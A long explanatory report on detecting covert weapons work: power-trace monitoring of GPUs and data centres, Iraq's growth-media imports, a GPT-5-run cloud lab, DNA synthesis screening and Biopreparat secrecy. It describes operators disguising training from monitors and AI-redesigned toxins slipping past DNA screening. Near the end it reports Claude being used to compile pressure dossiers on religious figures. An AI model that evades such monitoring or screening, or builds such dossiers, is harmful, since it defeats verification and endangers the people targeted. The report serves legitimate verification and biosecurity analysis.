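The computer chooses one frequency *k* per frame to give the whole sequence the highest total score. *L* measures how far each chosen frequency stands out from the others in its frame, and *λ* sets the penalty for jumping to a different frequency in the next frame. A rhythm that persists and drifts slowly gets a high score, while random fluctuations do not. In one example, ordinary inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

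The method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings that contained no training run. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. But Kimpson and colleagues generated all the recordings from a mathematical model of a data centre, and they had not checked their model of inference against measurements from a real data centre.

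Their method also detects any sufficiently regular cycle, whether or not it comes from training. They list possible causes of false alarms, including non-AI programs that run in loops and the GPU's power controller. Like training, large scientific simulations often alternate between calculation and communication, so either a warhead simulation or a weather forecast might set off the alarm.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a GPU's supply current during the work its operator had declared, then looked for anything that differed from those recordings, instead of training a detector to recognize forbidden work. The inspector needs temporary access to the operator's GPU to make the reference recordings, and a probe on its power cable for as long as the monitoring lasts.

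Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 running a small language model. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. His detector repeatedly splits the reference recordings at random and gives a new five-second window a high score if only a few splits separate it from the rest. It raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

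The detector flagged every window of openly run training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if probes on 50,000 GPUs each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 5,700 an hour.

The reference recordings also have to cover everything the operator does. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm more than 99.9 per cent of the time the GPU was idle. When he used only a few minutes of recordings from a single day, the detector flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

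| Study | Access | What an alarm indicates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on each GPU's power cable | Training | One GPU, 930 real traces |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A secure meter on the building's supply | A regular cycle like that of training | Synthetic traces |
| Kimpson | Supervised recordings on the operator's GPU, then a probe on its cable | Work that differs from the declaration | One GPU, 23.4 hours of real recordings |

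All three studies also tested their detectors against operators who tried to disguise their training. The detectors caught most of the disguised training, although some missed a substantial share in the hardest cases. The disguise often slowed the training or required extra computing.

Detectors may not transfer well from one setting to another. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their classifier, and Kimpson applied both to his recordings from the same type of GPU. Of the windows in which the model was reading prompts, one version misclassified about 2 per cent as training and the other misclassified all of them. An inspector with only the published accuracy figures would not have known which result to expect.

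### Earlier work on supercomputers

Supercomputer centres had a practical reason to identify programs long before anyone proposed to monitor AI training. Scientists apply for computing time by explaining what they want to calculate, and the centre has to trust that they do it. In 2014, researchers were caught mining digital currency on a supercomputer that belonged to the US National Science Foundation.

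In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines* (Peisert, 2010), Sean Peisert of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined how to tell whether a job resembled the user's normal work, whether it matched the application for computing time, and whether it looked like something the centre did not allow. He used records of the messages that processors send one another during a calculation, which many centres already collected to find out why programs were slow.

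Peisert's first attempt used data from every processor and worked badly. Results improved when he used averages for the whole job and details from only two processors, one that usually coordinates the others and one typical of the rest. Two of his methods then identified eight of nine test cases correctly. The sample was small, and he called the work preliminary.

His errors are more informative for weapons detection than his successes. When a method misidentified a code, it usually mistook it for one with a similar algorithm. For example, one method confused two codes that both divide space into a grid and repeatedly update each point from its neighbours. Many physical simulations work this way, whatever their purpose.

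Peisert also developed, with Charles McParland, a technology that infers what a computer is doing from its electricity use. Berkeley Lab lists detecting misuse among the technology's applications. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) reports experiments from 2015 to 2017 in which a single sensor measured the current drawn by a rack of 36 computers. The computers ran test programs that imitate common scientific calculations, including some based on fluid dynamics.

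When only one program ran at a time, the classifier identified three of the ten perfectly but did much worse with others. It detected every run of a sorting program, but about five out of six times that it reported that program, something else was running (100 per cent recall, 17 per cent precision). It correctly identified only 3 per cent of another program's runs, which it often misclassified as a third program.

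The classifier could recognise only programs that Copos and Peisert had recorded in advance. They argued that this was acceptable at a scientific centre, where a few dozen programs account for most of the computing. The limitation is more serious for an inspector looking for a secret weapons code, since the laboratory that wrote the code is unlikely to provide a recording.

### When weapons and civilian work share a code

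Even a classifier that identified every program correctly would often fail to show what the program was for, because weapons designers and civilian engineers solve many of the same equations, sometimes with the same software.

In 1976 John Hallquist of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote DYNA3D to calculate the impact of nuclear bombs dropped at low altitude. The program represents an object as a mesh of small elements and calculates how the forces of a collision deform each one. According to the Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation*, DYNA3D became the basis for the software car makers use to simulate crashes. The laboratory credits Hallquist with founding the company that sold the commercial version, LS-DYNA.

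MCNP, a code from Los Alamos National Laboratory, has a similar history. It follows many simulated particles and uses random numbers to decide what happens to each one. Scientists first used this technique on a computer at Los Alamos to predict the rate of neutron chain reactions in fission devices, according to Los Alamos Science's *A Monte Carlo Code for Particle Transport* (1994). The laboratory now lists medical physics, radiation protection, reactor design and oil exploration among MCNP's uses.

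In both codes, a weapons calculation differs from a civilian one mainly in its input, which describes the shapes, materials and conditions to simulate. Different inputs may change a program's power trace, but none of these studies showed that an observer could infer the simulated object from the trace. Peisert left the effect of different inputs on a code's fingerprint to later research. Copos and Peisert gave each program the same input in every run.

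Distinguishing training from inference does not help much either, since a simulation is neither training nor inference. If a weapons designer asks an existing language model for help, as the engineers of the Aires Tide test vehicle did, the power trace shows inference, as it would if a student used the model to write an essay. The prompts would differ, and the AI provider may be able to read them.

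### Ten weapons jobs among 100,000

Suppose someone did build a detector for weapons simulations that was as good as the best of these results might suggest. Suppose also that a group of data centres runs 100,000 jobs in a month, of which 10 are weapons-related. The detector flags 97 per cent of the weapons jobs and 3 per cent of the innocent ones.

| | Jobs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
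| Weapons-related | 10 | about 10 | about 0 |
| Innocent | 99,990 | about 3,000 | about 96,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 3,010 | about 96,990 |

The chance that a flagged job is weapons-related is the detector's precision:

$$\frac{10 \times 0.97}{10 \times 0.97 + 99{,}990 \times 0.03} \approx 0.3\%$$

About 1 alarm in 310 would be correct. If each alarm took an investigator four hours to check, one month's alarms would take about 12,000 hours, or more than six years of one person's work.

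Most alarms are false because only one job in 10,000 is a weapons job. Higher recall would hardly help, because the detector already catches nearly all the weapons jobs. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000 non-weapons jobs. None of the experiments was large enough to demonstrate such a low rate.

The example also assumes a more accurate detector than is likely. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97 per cent is an overall accuracy for classes that look quite different from one another, measured on a sample with plenty of each. A weapons detector would have to separate jobs that may run the same code, so its error rates would probably be much higher.

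False alarms would be concentrated among certain customers, which makes the problem slightly easier. A car maker whose crash simulations resemble the forbidden work would set off the detector repeatedly. If 60 such companies caused all 3,000 false alarms, investigators could examine 60 companies instead of 3,000 jobs. But they would then have to decide whether to ignore later alarms from companies they had cleared, and a weapons job could cause one of those alarms.

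### What declarations, inspections and customer records add

If an operator declares its jobs in advance, a monitor only has to check whether a chip is running the declared job, which is simpler than determining whether the job is for a weapon. Kimpson's method treats any undeclared work as an anomaly, whatever its purpose. This helps detect weapons work because a company that had declared only AI services could not easily run a large physical simulation unnoticed. During non-AI work, his monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time.

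Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material. An anomaly gives inspectors a reason to ask questions but does not prove a violation, because the operator may have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan.

The declaration has to be specific, because if an operator declares only "engineering simulation", a weapons calculation may fit both the description and the reference recordings. Inspectors also have to supervise those recordings, since a detector will accept any computation they contain. Kimpson advises inspectors to test the monitor regularly with work that should trigger an alarm, because a monitor that never raises one may be broken.

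Inspectors could also compare the amount of declared work with the electricity a site uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how much hidden computing is consistent with a power trace. According to the paper, the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work. A large unexplained surplus in electricity use would be worth investigating, though it would not show what the extra computing was for.

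Someone usually has to look at the job itself to find out what it is simulating. An inspector could examine the input files, read the source code or ask the operator to repeat part of the calculation. For a shared code such as LS-DYNA, the input files would often show whether the object was a car. There is some precedent for this kind of access, since American export licences for supercomputers could once require auditing software. But input files contain a company's designs, and few companies would show them to a foreign inspector because of an alarm that was almost certainly false.

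Customer records could help investigators decide which alarms to check first. Copos and Peisert describe two common arrangements at supercomputer centres. Some admit only carefully vetted employees, while others admit outside scientists, who must formally apply and list the programs they expect to use. A commercial data centre could ask customers for similar information. A neutron calculation from a hospital's radiotherapy department would then need less attention than the same calculation from a trading company with no known scientists.

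Using declarations and customer records to rule out jobs can greatly raise the base rate among those that remain. Suppose investigators can set aside 98,000 of the 100,000 jobs this way, and all ten weapons jobs are among the remaining 2,000. With the same error rates, the detector would produce about 10 correct alarms and 60 false ones, so one in seven would be correct instead of one in 310. But if the weapons team had a convincing front company, its jobs might be among the 98,000 set aside.

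These measures would work best against a small group that rents computers from a company in a cooperative country. They might then give early warning, since the computing happens before anyone builds a prototype. They would be much less useful against a state. A weapons laboratory with its own computers has no outside provider to monitor it, and its government is unlikely to let foreign inspectors put probes on the power cables. Other countries would first have to find the data centre, from chip purchases or satellite images, and then persuade that government to open it.

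## Iraq's growth media and today's automated laboratories

In 1995 United Nations inspectors used sales records for growth media to help make Iraq admit that it had run a biological weapons programme. Hospital laboratories routinely grow microbes in these media to find out what has infected a patient. In one year Iraq had imported enough to last its hospitals almost two centuries.

Iraq bought so much growth media because it was producing biological agents in bulk. Research takes far less material, and an AI model can now order experiments from a robotic laboratory that uses a drop of liquid for each one. Analysts can learn little about such small experiments from purchases of supplies, so detection depends more on what the laboratory and its DNA suppliers know about their customers.

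### How the purchases gave Iraq away

After the Gulf War, the Security Council set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq gave up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq claimed that its only military biology work had been basic research by ten people.

The Federation of American Scientists' *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* reports that in autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance, which compares what a country has acquired with what it can account for. That December, UNSCOM asked several governments what they knew about sales of biological materials to Iraq. The news agency JTA, citing the Times, wrote that Israel had provided copies of documents for 10 tons of growth media that a British company had sold to Iraq in the 1980s. When a member of Parliament asked in April 1995 which Western companies had supplied Iraq,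 a British minister declined to discuss what UNSCOM had told the government (Hansard, 1995).

The full amount was much larger than 10 tons. Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988 alone, according to UNSCOM's report of 10 April (United Nations, 1995). By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year.

$$\frac{39{,}000\ \text{kg}}{200\ \text{kg a year}} = 195\ \text{years}$$

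The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years, so hospitals could have used about a tonne before the rest expired. It also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less, because opened media spoils quickly.

The Middle East Policy Council notes that the buyer was an import division of the ministry responsible for military industry. Iraq offered several explanations, and UNSCOM answered each one.

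| Iraq's explanation | UNSCOM's answer |
|---|---|
| The division bought the media for hospital laboratories | The order left out the types that hospitals used most |
| The amounts and the packaging were a one-off mistake | Iraq bought more in 1989 and 1990, while the health ministry went on ordering small amounts for itself |
| Hospitals received the 17 tonnes that were missing, and rioters destroyed it all after the war | By Iraq's own account, no hospital outside the riot areas had received any, and Iraq never sent replacements from the 22 tonnes it still had |
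| Documents showed that a health ministry store had received the media | Iraq admitted that it had "recreated" the documents |

The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives a later total of 42 tonnes imported before 1991, which is consistent with extra purchases in other years.

UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account from April 1996, reports that at least two Security Council members were pressing to lift the trade sanctions on Iraq in March 1995, and that the growth media convinced them Iraq was hiding a major programme.

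On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995).

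The purchase records therefore helped produce the first admission but not the second. Iraq's wish to end the sanctions also contributed to the first. According to the *Note by the Secretary-General* of June 1995, Iraq's deputy prime minister offered to settle the biological question at the end of that month if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good.

### Why the comparison worked

The excess was so large that the inspectors did not need accurate figures. Iraq's numbers for hospital consumption kept changing, and UNSCOM considered them imprecise. But even if hospitals had used ten times as much as Iraq reported, the 1988 imports would have lasted almost twenty years, about four times the shelf life. An excess of 50 per cent would have meant very little, since hospitals build up reserves and clerks sometimes order the wrong amount.

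Iraq could falsify its own purchase records, but it could not change the copies the seller held. Its false documents might have been believed if the only evidence had been in Baghdad.

Growth media is also easier to judge than equipment because laboratories use it up, so an inspector can estimate how much a hospital should need in a year. Inspectors can't make a similar estimate for a fermenter, a tank in which microbes multiply, because a brewery or a vaccine plant can use the same one for decades. By 1998 UNSCOM was tracking 1,335 pieces of tagged equipment, and it had to monitor breweries and university laboratories as well as more obviously suspect sites.

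Many innocent factories own container-filling machines and fermenters, but few have a reason to lie about where the equipment is. Iraq's purchases therefore became informative when it lied about them. It had bought four filling machines, supposedly for an undeclared pesticide project. Iraq claimed that bombing had destroyed them, although it had earlier said that it moved all the equipment out before the bombing and lost none. It also bought a fermenter for Al Hakam, a plant it described as an animal-feed factory, and falsely certified that the fermenter was going somewhere else.

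UNSCOM had powers that an intelligence agency usually lacks. Its inspectors could enter sites, count drums and question staff, and Iraq was legally required to explain what they found. When Iraq could not, UNSCOM inferred a high risk that it had used the supplies for weapons. A government that is not under such inspection does not have to explain why it ordered too much growth media.

Even with these powers, the United Nations inspectors never completed the material balance. After the July admission, they suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing media. In 1999 they reported that they had no firm basis for either side of the calculation.

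Iraq's largest imports of growth media preceded its first filled bombs by about two years, but they gave the outside world no usable warning. UNSCOM, which was created after the war, made the comparison only in 1994. To improve future warning, it was preparing a database in June 1995 to track other countries' sales of dual-use goods to Iraq.

### An AI model at a robotic laboratory

An automated laboratory can do a lot of research without anyone ordering supplies by the tonne. OpenAI (2026) reported in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* that it had connected its GPT-5 model to a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that takes orders from remote users. The laboratory, in Boston, belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 had the harmless task of finding a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein outside living cells. Finding a good mixture takes many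 attempts because the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how the laboratory carried out GPT-5's experiments. GPT-5 designed the experiments in batches. Each design specified what to put in the hundreds of tiny wells on a plastic plate. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out with the ingredients in stock. Ginkgo's software then turned the remaining designs into instructions for the machines, which mixed the liquids, kept the plates warm and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote up its reasoning in a laboratory notebook and designed the next batch.

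People did most of the handling that the robots could not, including preparing and loading the supplies. They also wrote the robots' procedures in advance and bought some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Before the fourth of the six rounds, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the best existing recipe.

After six months, the cost of a gram of the protein had fallen 40 per cent, from $698 with that published recipe to $422. The laboratory had run more than 580 plates and tested 36,000 mixtures. The researchers count 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in the six rounds themselves. The last three rounds took only two months.

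GPT-5's share of the saving is less certain. The researchers compared its mixtures with a published recipe, not with the work of scientists using the same robots, and they also improved two of the main ingredients during the project. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautioned against crediting AI with all of the gains. One of the new mixtures, tried on twelve other proteins, produced detectable amounts of nine. The project is good evidence that a model can direct months of routine optimisation with little human handling, but weak evidence about harder biology. It provides no evidence about how much a model helps a novice at the bench.

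A weapons programme might need fewer experiments if it chose them better, but here cheap automation led to a very large number of extremely small ones. The robots tested each of the 36,000 mixtures four times in drops of 20 millionths of a litre, using about three litres in total. That is too little to notice when comparing a country's imports with its hospitals' needs.

This mainly affects warning of the research stage. A state that wanted to produce what Iraq produced, in similar amounts, would still need bulk supplies, even if its research had used very few. The old comparison would be less useful for an agent that spreads from person to person, because its makers might need much less of it.

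### What the laboratory's records contain

Work done in a remote laboratory leaves detailed records rather than large purchases. From the fourth round of the Ginkgo project on, the data given to GPT-5 included ingredient batch numbers, machine settings and liquid-dispensing errors. A commercial laboratory working for an outside customer would leave records with several companies.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
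|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model; the model's notes | The AI provider | What the user was trying to achieve |
| Customer's name and payments | The laboratory | Who ordered the work, or the name of a front company |
| Experiment designs and ingredients | The laboratory and the customer | What the robots mixed |
| Machine logs and results | The laboratory and the customer | What happened and how well it worked |
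| DNA sequences | The laboratory and any outside DNA supplier | What the DNA is for, if someone recognises it |
| Orders for chemicals and plastic plates | The laboratory's suppliers | How much the whole laboratory uses |

An investigator could learn far more from these records together than UNSCOM could from invoices and drums. But no outside supplier has all of them. Ginkgo made the DNA for its project and paid another company, Genewiz, to produce it in quantity. A supplier in that position knows the laboratory but may not know who the laboratory is working for. A company selling growth media to a laboratory with many customers would have the same problem. It could compare the laboratory's total orders with those of similar businesses, but it couldn't distinguish one customer's project within that total.

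The laboratory is in the best position to notice something wrong, provided that someone there checks. The checking program in the Ginkgo project tested only whether the robots could carry out an experiment. In one case, GPT-5 made an arithmetic error that left every well in a plate with nothing but two sugars. The robots prepared the plate anyway, and it produced no protein. A program that accepts a pointless experiment because the volumes are right would also accept a dangerous one, so a laboratory needs a separate review of what its customers are making.

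The AI provider may hold some evidence of intent, since people also use models to draft procurement requests. An investigator would need records from at least two companies, and perhaps help from courts in two countries, to connect such a request to an experiment.

### When the state owns the laboratory

A commercial laboratory can refuse a customer, report an order to the police or give its files to a court, but a state weapons laboratory with the same robots would do none of this. If it also ran its AI model on its own computers, as Los Alamos did, no AI provider would have a record of the work.

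Foreign observers would then have to rely on equipment purchases again. Machines that dispense liquids or read plates are standard in drug companies and universities, and a government can easily justify buying a hundred of them. As with the computers bought for China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the buyer's name might be the only suspicious part of the order. If a state made its own supplies, foreign sellers would have no invoices for them. In Iraq's case, such invoices were the evidence the government could not alter.

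Records of automated experiments, like monitoring of rented computers, are therefore most useful against small groups. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can be an obstacle to both small groups and states, but states have more ways around them.

### Screening orders for DNA

A researcher can design a protein on a computer without leaving a physical trace. To make the protein, someone has to obtain DNA that encodes it, often from a company that manufactures sequences to order. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) calls this step a key choke point, because it is where a digital design becomes physical.

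Many DNA companies already screen their orders with software that compares each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, the company investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Jason Gammack, an executive at one of these companies, calls this "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). A company that skips the checks saves money and may win customers from those that do them.

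AI threatens the matching step because a design program can propose a protein that does the same job as a known toxin but has a quite different sequence, so the software may find no match. A team led by Microsoft tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025). They used freely available AI programs to redesign hazardous proteins, then checked whether the screening software would detect the new versions. They generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and the software did not catch them reliably.

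The team worked with four DNA synthesis companies on a fix, according to the summary on *The Paraphrase Project*. After the update, the screening tools caught 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most dangerous, GlobalSpec reported. The test was run only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3 per cent would have worked as proteins. Finding out would require making and testing them, which could take many orders, and each order might trigger an alert.

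The repair held up in a harder test that Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) published in July as *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They gave four updated tools only short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two still worked well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggested that current design programs may be unable to evade the updated tools without changing a protein so much that they ruin it.

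Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. They have withheld the detailed data from the public because it could help someone evade the tools, though other scientists can apply for access. Their main conclusion still counts against the products, because they expect better design programs to eventually defeat any tool that relies on resemblance to known sequences. A replacement, which nobody has ready for use, would have to predict what a sequence does or combine the sequence with information about the customer and the customer's other orders.

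### The rules in 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, fifteen months after the deadline in the president's executive order. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify their customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, will test the screening tools. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

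The reporting rule could provide warning because an investigator would learn of a suspicious order before the buyer had the DNA, whereas UNSCOM found its evidence six years after the delivery. Flagged orders will go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which might notice a pattern across suppliers that no single company could see. The eight-year rule would also help later investigations. Under such a rule, records of Iraq's 1988 purchases would still have been on file in 1994.

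The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many older machines are already in use, and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, "US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"). She also noted that scientists can modify existing DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence.

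The largest gap is that the policy exempts private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money, though their suppliers may choose to screen them anyway. A small group planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal research grant. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Science that he hoped companies would extend the checks to all their customers. NTI wants Congress to require this by combining two pending bills. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA companies screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

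Congress has unusually broad support for acting. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. A screening law would cost AI companies little because DNA suppliers would do most of the work, but many suppliers want one too. The November policy has no guaranteed budget. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed it as real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

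An American law would still not cover much of the world's supply of synthetic DNA. About 34 per cent of DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting screening on the agenda of the two governments' AI talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to adopt them. But suppliers that sell only in their own country, or that belong to the government, would have little reason to do so.

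Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, set a goal of having more than 80 per cent of providers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep buyers from finding out which companies might let a dangerous order through. Even 80 per cent coverage would do little to stop a determined buyer who knew which companies these were, because the buyer would need only one.

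## The Soviet Biopreparat programme and the number of people who know

Purchase records helped to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. The Soviet programme was far larger, but Western governments learned how large only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists defected. He worked for Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and officially made medicines.

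Anyone who knows about a secret weapon may talk, defect or sell documents. If AI does much of the research, fewer people need to know, so other governments have fewer chances to hear about the programme. But more of the work is then stored in computer files, which a spy can steal.

### How Biopreparat stayed secret

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that a top secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat in 1971. The Soviet government formally founded it in April 1974, two years after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons. Its scientists were to use genetic engineering, then new, to make microbes more useful in war than natural ones. Because the work broke the treaty, officials classified it even more strictly than nuclear weapons.

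The cover story was convincing because much of it was true. By 1988 Biopreparat had about 40 sites in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* reports that about half the staff worked on new weapons and half on cures and antidotes. Some factories made civilian products in peacetime and could switch to weapons in a war, so a visitor would have seen an ordinary drug plant.

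There appears to be no reliable count of how many employees knew Biopreparat's real purpose. Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories. All had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. These scientists therefore knew what kind of work they were doing, but even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions made at the top.

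Few people elsewhere in the government knew either. American researchers interviewed high-level Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993, and Zilinskas found no mention of biology in the two volumes of results. But information spread informally among the scientists. Military researchers told their Biopreparat colleagues things those colleagues were not supposed to know, sometimes while relaxing together after work.

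The programme stayed secret even after a deadly accident. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. When reports reached the West, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. This was good evidence of an accident at one army site, but it revealed little about Biopreparat's supposedly civilian network.

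Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, in March according to Zilinskas and in October according to other accounts. He described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to admit inspectors, who toured four sites in 1991. They found sterile tanks and laboratories stripped of equipment, and their hosts evaded their questions. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme the same year.

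Biopreparat had existed for 15 years when Pasechnik became the first of its staff to defect. One of its plants, in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tonnes of anthrax spores in ten months. Pasechnik gave Western governments the evidence they needed to confront Moscow, but he defected too late to warn them while the weapons were still being developed.

### How headcount affects the chance of a leak

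Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that huge scientific hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. If the number of people who know stays constant, the chance *L* that the secret is out after *t* years is:

$$L = 1 - e^{-t\left[1-(1-p)^{N}\right]}$$

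*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that each person reveals it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them does so that year. Grimes estimated *p* at about 4 in a million.

If 30,000 people know, the chance of a leak is about 11.5 per cent in any one year and about 68 per cent over ten years. If only 300 know, it is about 0.12 per cent in any one year and about 1.2 per cent over ten years.

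Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each one came out, and calculated *p* from that.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | *p*, in leaks per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM programme, which spied on internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
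| Unreliable forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The calculation for 30,000 people therefore only extends the PRISM case from six years to ten. It provides no independent evidence about a programme of Biopreparat's size.

These data have serious weaknesses. All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that are still being kept makes people look less discreet than they are. Nobody can measure this bias, because secrets still being kept cannot be counted. Grimes acknowledges the bias but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff, although far fewer people probably knew about the programme, and this makes each person look more discreet.

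The FBI estimate is also about 60 times the other two. Grimes used the lowest value because he wanted to give his imaginary conspirators every advantage. That was reasonable for his purpose, but an intelligence agency needs the most likely value. The choice makes an enormous difference for small groups:

| People who know | Chance of a leak in ten years, lowest *p* | Chance of a leak in ten years, highest *p* |
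|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 11% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |

Another weakness is the assumption that people leak independently. In a police state, the same fear keeps everyone quiet, and when the state weakens, everyone becomes freer to talk at the same time. Pasechnik defected the year communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and Alibek defected after the Soviet Union dissolved. Two defections are too few to prove a pattern, but their timing is what one would expect if fear had kept the staff silent.

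Fear shared by a programme's staff makes long periods of secrecy more likely than the formula suggests. If half of all governments frightened their staff so badly that nobody ever leaked, and staff everywhere else leaked at twice Grimes's rate, the average *p* would stay the same. But the chance that a programme with 30,000 insiders leaks within ten years would fall from 68 to 44 per cent.

People often ignore the first leak of a secret, but Grimes also treats a single leak as enough to expose it. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist who exposed the forensic scandal, had written to his superiors hundreds of times before it became public. Any delay in recognising a leak reduces the time an intelligence agency has to act on the warning.

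The original paper also contains a mathematical error. When a group's members gradually die, its formula allows the probability that the secret has already come out to fall, which is impossible. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, corrects this by adding up the risk over time. If the number of people stays constant, both versions give the same answer.

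For Biopreparat, the estimated chance of a leak depends almost entirely on who counts as an insider. If 30,000 people knew for 15 years, Grimes's lowest *p* gives an 82 per cent chance of a leak. With 3,000 insiders, the chance is only 17 per cent, which would make the long silence unsurprising. The formula is too crude to predict when a particular programme will leak, but it supports Grimes's more modest conclusion that keeping a secret for a long time probably depends more on having few insiders than on having unusually discreet ones.

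### One office and one engineer

Some evidence suggests that AI already lets fewer people do the same work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts, but now a single office uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

In what appears to be the same case, one operator used Anthropic's Claude models to run four lines of work at once. Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages and turned them into dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan exiles and members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The dossiers noted anything the state could use to pressure them.

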